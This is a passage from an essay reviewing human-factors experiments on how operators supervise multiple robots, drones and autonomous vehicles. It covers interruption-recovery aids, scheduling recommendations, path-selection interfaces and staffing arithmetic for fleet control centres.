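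Alerts can themselves interrupt other work. St. John and Smallman advise against pop-up windows for routine changes because the windows cover part of the map and force the operator to attend to even trivial changes. They prefer a quiet sound or a short list beside the map.

### Software that chooses the next unit

When several units need help, software can recommend which one to open. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) develops such recommendations for a simulated building search. Operators had eight minutes to send robots in, collect up to 22 objects and get every robot out. They scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside when time ran out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for examining a camera image.

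In a first experiment, 16 people supervised two, four, six and eight robots. They scored best with four to six. With eight, they could have left some robots outside, but only three people did. The others sent in too many and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

The researchers then built a simulation of the operator and robots from four components:

- how a robot's situation changes while the operator deals with it, including how long that takes
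- how its situation changes while the operator leaves it alone
- how long the operator takes to choose the next robot
- which robot the operator chooses

The researchers kept the first three as observed and changed the fourth. A candidate rule ranked robots by what they needed, such as a destination or help with an object, and could use a different ranking in each minute. With 24 possible rankings in each of eight minutes, there are 24⁸ possible rules, or about 110 billion. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps, combines and alters the most successful candidates.

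The simulation predicted that its best rule would raise the average score with eight robots by nearly three points. Operators would collect more than one extra object and lose fewer than half as many robots. Some of the advice was clearly sensible, such as giving low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes.

Twelve new participants tried three versions of the interface, each with eight robots. In the manual version, they chose robots themselves. The guided version highlighted the recommended robots in orange but still let participants choose. In the automatic version, the software chose the next robot when participants pressed a "Next" button, although they could temporarily exclude a robot.

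About 50 percent of choices matched the rule in the manual version, 60 percent in the guided version and more than 95 percent in the automatic version. Following the rule more closely did not produce the predicted gain in scores, which did not differ significantly between the versions and were lowest on average in the automatic one.

One cause was a computer upgrade between the experiments. It made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive and cut the average time to find a city from 20 seconds to 15. The researchers had to correct the simulation before they could judge its predictions fairly.

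The other cause, which matters more for fleets, is that participants spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction in the automatic version than in the manual one. Crandall and colleagues think that people who had not chosen a robot themselves sometimes needed longer to understand its situation. An operator who would otherwise start a new interaction every ten seconds would have about 14 percent fewer interactions because of this delay. When the researchers put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions agreed with the results.

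The rule may therefore have been reasonable but enforced in a way that made reorientation harder. Operators learn about a unit partly by choosing it, so when software makes the choice, they can be left to do that learning while they reorient. This may also help explain why advice did not improve performance in the experiments that Lewis, Chien and colleagues reanalysed.

Participants reported a lower workload with the automatic version, but eight of the twelve liked it least. Eight liked the guided version best, and several said its highlights drew their attention to robots they might have missed. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement from guidance. Highlighting is still the safer choice for a real fleet, because the operator can ignore it when the software hasn't detected that a vehicle is blocking an ambulance.

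### Choosing a path instead of drawing one

Once the operator understands a problem, the controls largely determine how long the solution takes. Colley and colleagues compared their three ways of guiding vehicles through roadworks when operators faced one to four simultaneous requests. Each of the 23 participants tried all twelve combinations, with two minutes per combination to resolve all the requests.

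A vehicle had to travel 600 metres and already had a path for the first 200. The number of inputs needed for the remaining 400 depended on the method. The table gives the minimum number at the initial zoom level, with participants' average ratings.

| Method | Minimum inputs per vehicle | Workload (20-point scale) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 3 | 6.1 | 82 |
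| Placing points | 7 | 8.0 | 65 |
| Dragging a path with the mouse | 10 | 9.7 | 58 |

Participants left requests unattended for the least time when they chose suggested paths, regardless of the number of requests. They did worst when they dragged paths, and unresolved requests rose especially sharply when they guided four vehicles this way. Vehicles also stayed closest to the middle of the lane when participants used suggested paths.

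Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be a suitable range. Participants were more satisfied with one request (average −0.86) than with two (−0.47), on a scale where lower numbers mean greater satisfaction. This contradicts the paper's statement that participants were most satisfied with two, which is its reason for suggesting that two may be ideal.

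The experiment favored suggested paths because at least one of them was always usable. A real vehicle that detected the roadworks well enough to suggest a good path might need help only because a rule stopped it from proceeding. If it had misidentified the cones, all its suggestions might be wrong. The simulation also had no video delay, and the participants were 24 years old on average and played video games for about 13 hours a week.

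Colley and colleagues therefore recommend that operators normally choose a suggested path and place points only as a fallback. This is a form of flexible delegation, as in the interface that shortened capture-the-flag missions. Vehicle 4's operator could approve a path around the trench with one click, or place points if every suggestion ran too close to the workers.

Solving problems faster can greatly reduce waiting in a busy fleet. In the queueing model, six units that each run for 300 seconds between problems wait an average of 85 seconds if each intervention takes 60 seconds. Cutting interventions to 40 seconds reduces the average wait to 36 seconds, slightly less than for four units with 60-second interventions. With the faster controls, the operator could supervise six units instead of four without longer waits, provided that the two extra units did not slow noticing or understanding.

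### Why instant replay costs time

After helping vehicle 4, the operator has to find out what the other five vehicles did in the meantime. A cue such as a vehicle's number can remind the operator of an unfinished plan, but it can't show that vehicle 1 has reached a locked gate. Replaying a recording of the missed period at high speed seems an obvious solution, because the recording would include such events.

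In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes tested replay with 35 people who monitored about 50 aircraft around a simulated warship. In each 15-minute session, participants had to report about 36 significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards the ship or suddenly descending. The screen went blank five times per session, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

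Each participant used one of five displays. One showed only the current situation. Another added a button that replayed, at 20 times normal speed, everything since the last interruption began. A third marked changed aircraft with red triangles during the replay, and a fourth showed the triangles on the live map without a replay. The fifth, CHEX (Change History EXplicit), listed the time, aircraft and nature of each change in a table. Selecting a row highlighted that aircraft on the map.

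The table shows how long participants took to report changes with three of the displays. The times exclude the interruptions but include any time spent watching replays.

| Display | Changes during normal monitoring | Changes during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation only | 17 s | 23 s |
| With plain replay | 22 s | 32 s |
| With the change table | 1 s | 10 s |

Participants with the change table missed no changes and were 57 percent faster overall than those with no aid. Participants with plain replay did worse than those with no aid and reported only half of the changes. They still used the replay more than 30 times per session, although there were only five interruptions.

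Playing the recording takes time, even at high speed. A two-minute interruption took six seconds to replay, but the replay ran up to the present, so someone who started it two minutes after returning needed 12 seconds. If the average replay lasted six seconds, 31 of them would take up about three minutes of a 15-minute session. The operator isn't watching the live situation during a replay, so the replay in effect lengthens the interruption, as St. John and Smallman point out.

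Replay also leaves the hardest work to the operator. People are poor at spotting changes in a crowded scene, and a sped-up replay gives them less time to do it. An operator who notices an aircraft turning must remember which one it was and find it again on the live map.

Red triangles marking the changed aircraft reduced the number of missed changes when they appeared during a replay, and they disappeared when the replay ended. Triangles on the live map reduced misses further, but participants who had them made more errors than any other group. These participants knew which aircraft had changed but often had to guess what the change was.

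The experiment favoured the change table because the software already had the definition of a significant change, and the participants' whole job was to report changes that met it. A fleet's software would have to select the important events itself. If six delivery vehicles make 360 harmless stops an hour, the other five make about six during the 70 seconds the operator spends on vehicle 4. A table that listed every stop would bury vehicle 1's arrival at the gate among them.

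### Bookmarks on a timeline

A replay can skip the uneventful parts. Scott, Mercier and colleagues, in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, marked events such as new threats and route changes with icons on a timeline. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was when the event occurred. A second version also let people play back any stretch of the mission at about ten times normal speed.

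In 2006, nine students supervised four simulated drones in 35-minute missions. Some had one of two versions of a recovery aid, and the others had neither. Six times, they left for about two minutes to look up places on an online map in another room. Students with either version noticed 90 percent of the events they had missed, while those without the aid noticed 75 percent. Recovery times did not differ significantly.

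The timeline seemed most useful when the current map was misleading. In one case, a threat had appeared on a drone's route and was moving south, so the drone should have gone around it to the north, but someone who saw only the threat's current position could not know this. In such complex cases, students tended to recover fastest with bookmarks alone, probably because they could jump between events without watching the time in between.

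The timeline tended to slow participants down after simple changes. Some found it cluttered and relied mainly on the icons for threats and targets to make decisions. Scott and colleagues also report significantly better decisions in simple cases, but the p-value was 0.102, just above the lenient threshold of 0.1 they had chosen. All these results are tentative because the study had only nine participants in three groups.

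The next version gave mixed results. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) tested a tablet timeline for a commander overseeing a simulated drone team that protected a convoy. Six of the twelve participants were officer cadets, and only some participants had the timeline. Cadets with the timeline took an average of 25 seconds longer to recover than cadets without it. Among the other participants, the difference was only 1.25 seconds.

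Only two people clicked on the timeline, so using its replay function can't explain most of the delay. The cadets may have studied the timeline without touching it. Participants also found it distracting to look back and forth between the tablet and the large wall displays.

Later work was more favourable. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) evaluated an interactive timeline for the supervisor of a drone team. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* reports that people recovered faster and more accurately with it, but doesn't give the size of either gain. A 2013 review by Sasangohar, Scott and Donmez, *Interruption Management and Recovery in Time-critical Supervisory-level Tasks*, also describes a significant reduction in recovery time in Sasangohar's 2009 tests. The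 contrast with the 2008 results suggests that whether a timeline helps can depend on details such as where it appears.

### When the aid becomes another thing to watch

Operators usually do more than detect changes. *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 62 students defended a simulated ship. They classified aircraft as hostile or harmless, judged how soon the hostile ones would arrive and fired missiles at them. A third of the students had a change table modelled on CHEX, a third had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, and the rest had neither. Half of the four-minute sessions included a 24-second interruption.

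Both aids slowed the return to work. The first action after an interruption took 2.15 seconds without an aid, 2.57 with the change table and 2.95 with the timeline. Students with the change table reported a higher mental workload than those without an aid. Those with the timeline destroyed hostile aircraft significantly later, and those with the table tended to as well, but less strongly.

The students hardly looked at the aids. In the 40 seconds after an interruption, those with the change table spent about 5 percent of their viewing time on it, and they moved their eyes between parts of the screen less often than students without an aid. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that high workload caused some attentional tunneling.

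This experiment was unlikely to show a benefit from the change table. No aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or within 20 seconds of one, so students who ignored the table missed nothing urgent. The time to the first action also doesn't show whether a student had caught up. But the table did make students' defence worse, including in sessions without interruptions.

A fleet operator's job has elements of both experiments. A change table should help most when the operator has been away for a long time and several vehicles have done something important, so it could appear only on the operator's return instead of taking up part of the screen all day. St. John and Smallman found some support for this in a simulated mission, where people located key information more easily when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones stayed hidden until requested.

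### One person watches, another solves

The operator would have much less to catch up on if someone else helped vehicle 4, as in the Coventry experiment. Colley and colleagues describe a preliminary proposal by Schrank and Kettwich that divides the work of a control centre further. A coordinator would keep an overview of all incidents, some operators would manage fleets, and others would drive individual vehicles.

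Like a Waymo agent, the solver starts without context and has to spend time finding out what the monitor already knows. The extra 1.6 seconds in Crandall and colleagues' automatic version suggest that even an operator who has the whole team on screen loses time when they don't choose the unit themselves. Somebody arriving from another job would probably lose more.

Suppose a monitor takes 10 seconds to hand over vehicle 4, the solver takes 40 seconds instead of 30 to understand the street, and solving the problem still takes 40 seconds.

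| | One operator | Monitor and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 4 out of normal service | 105 s | 110 s |
| Nobody watching the other five | 70 s | 10 s |
| Staff time for the stop | 115 s | 90 s |

Vehicle 4 loses five seconds, but the monitor keeps track of the fleet almost without interruption. Afterwards, the solver only has to catch up on the next request. A good handover message, such as "roadworks, needs permission to cross solid line", could remove much of the solver's extra time.

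The staff time in the table leaves out the hours monitors spend watching when nothing is wrong. If each monitor watches seven vehicles and each vehicle stops once an hour, one solver can serve four monitors and be busy about 62 percent of the time. Five people look after 28 vehicles, or 5.6 each. If each vehicle stops six times an hour, three monitors need four solvers to hold the solvers' busy time at 70 percent. Seven people look after 21 vehicles, or three each.

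Separating monitoring from the other work can let each monitor watch more vehicles, even if the control centre as a whole supervises fewer vehicles per employee. The main benefit is that monitors can watch continuously. Bogg and Birrell tested only the monitoring role.

Another way to give solvers some context is to send them requests from streets they know. *NAVI*, a student poster by Chen, Korver and Phillips from Iowa State University, proposes assigning robotaxi requests by area or by type of problem. They built a simulator to test whether this improves awareness and workload, but their pilot had only two participants, so the benefit remains a hypothesis.

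Specialisation also breaks up the pool of operators. In the earlier example of ten agents sharing 30-second requests, the average wait was about two seconds. If the same ten people work in five pairs, each with its own area, the wait rises to about 29 seconds. Local knowledge would have to cut handling time to about 23 seconds for vehicles to get moving as quickly as with the shared pool. Sending each request to a local expert if one is free, and otherwise to anyone, would avoid most of the extra waiting.

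### Faster recovery or more units

To show that an aid raises span, researchers have to compare different numbers of units with and without it. The experiments on replay, timelines and change tables did not do this. The best of them show faster recovery or fewer missed events at a fixed fleet size. Crandall and colleagues tested their scheduling advice only with eight robots, where it did not significantly improve scores.

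Colley and colleagues come closest to showing how many vehicles one operator can supervise, because they varied both the method and the number of requests. Suggested paths clearly let participants handle more simultaneous requests in two minutes. But every vehicle needed help at once, and participants had no others to monitor, so the result doesn't give a fleet size.

The clearest demonstrated gains come from units that need people less often, such as the path-planning robots in Olsen and Wood's maze and the vehicles in the DARPA exercise.

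A recovery aid would help a busy fleet more than a quiet one. For the six delivery vehicles that each stop once an hour, cutting catch-up time from 45 seconds to 20 would save two and a half minutes an hour and lower utilization from 19 percent to 15, which is too little to justify adding many vehicles. In the busier fleet of six from the queueing model, saving 20 seconds of catch-up time after each 60-second intervention would cut the average wait by more than 40 percent.
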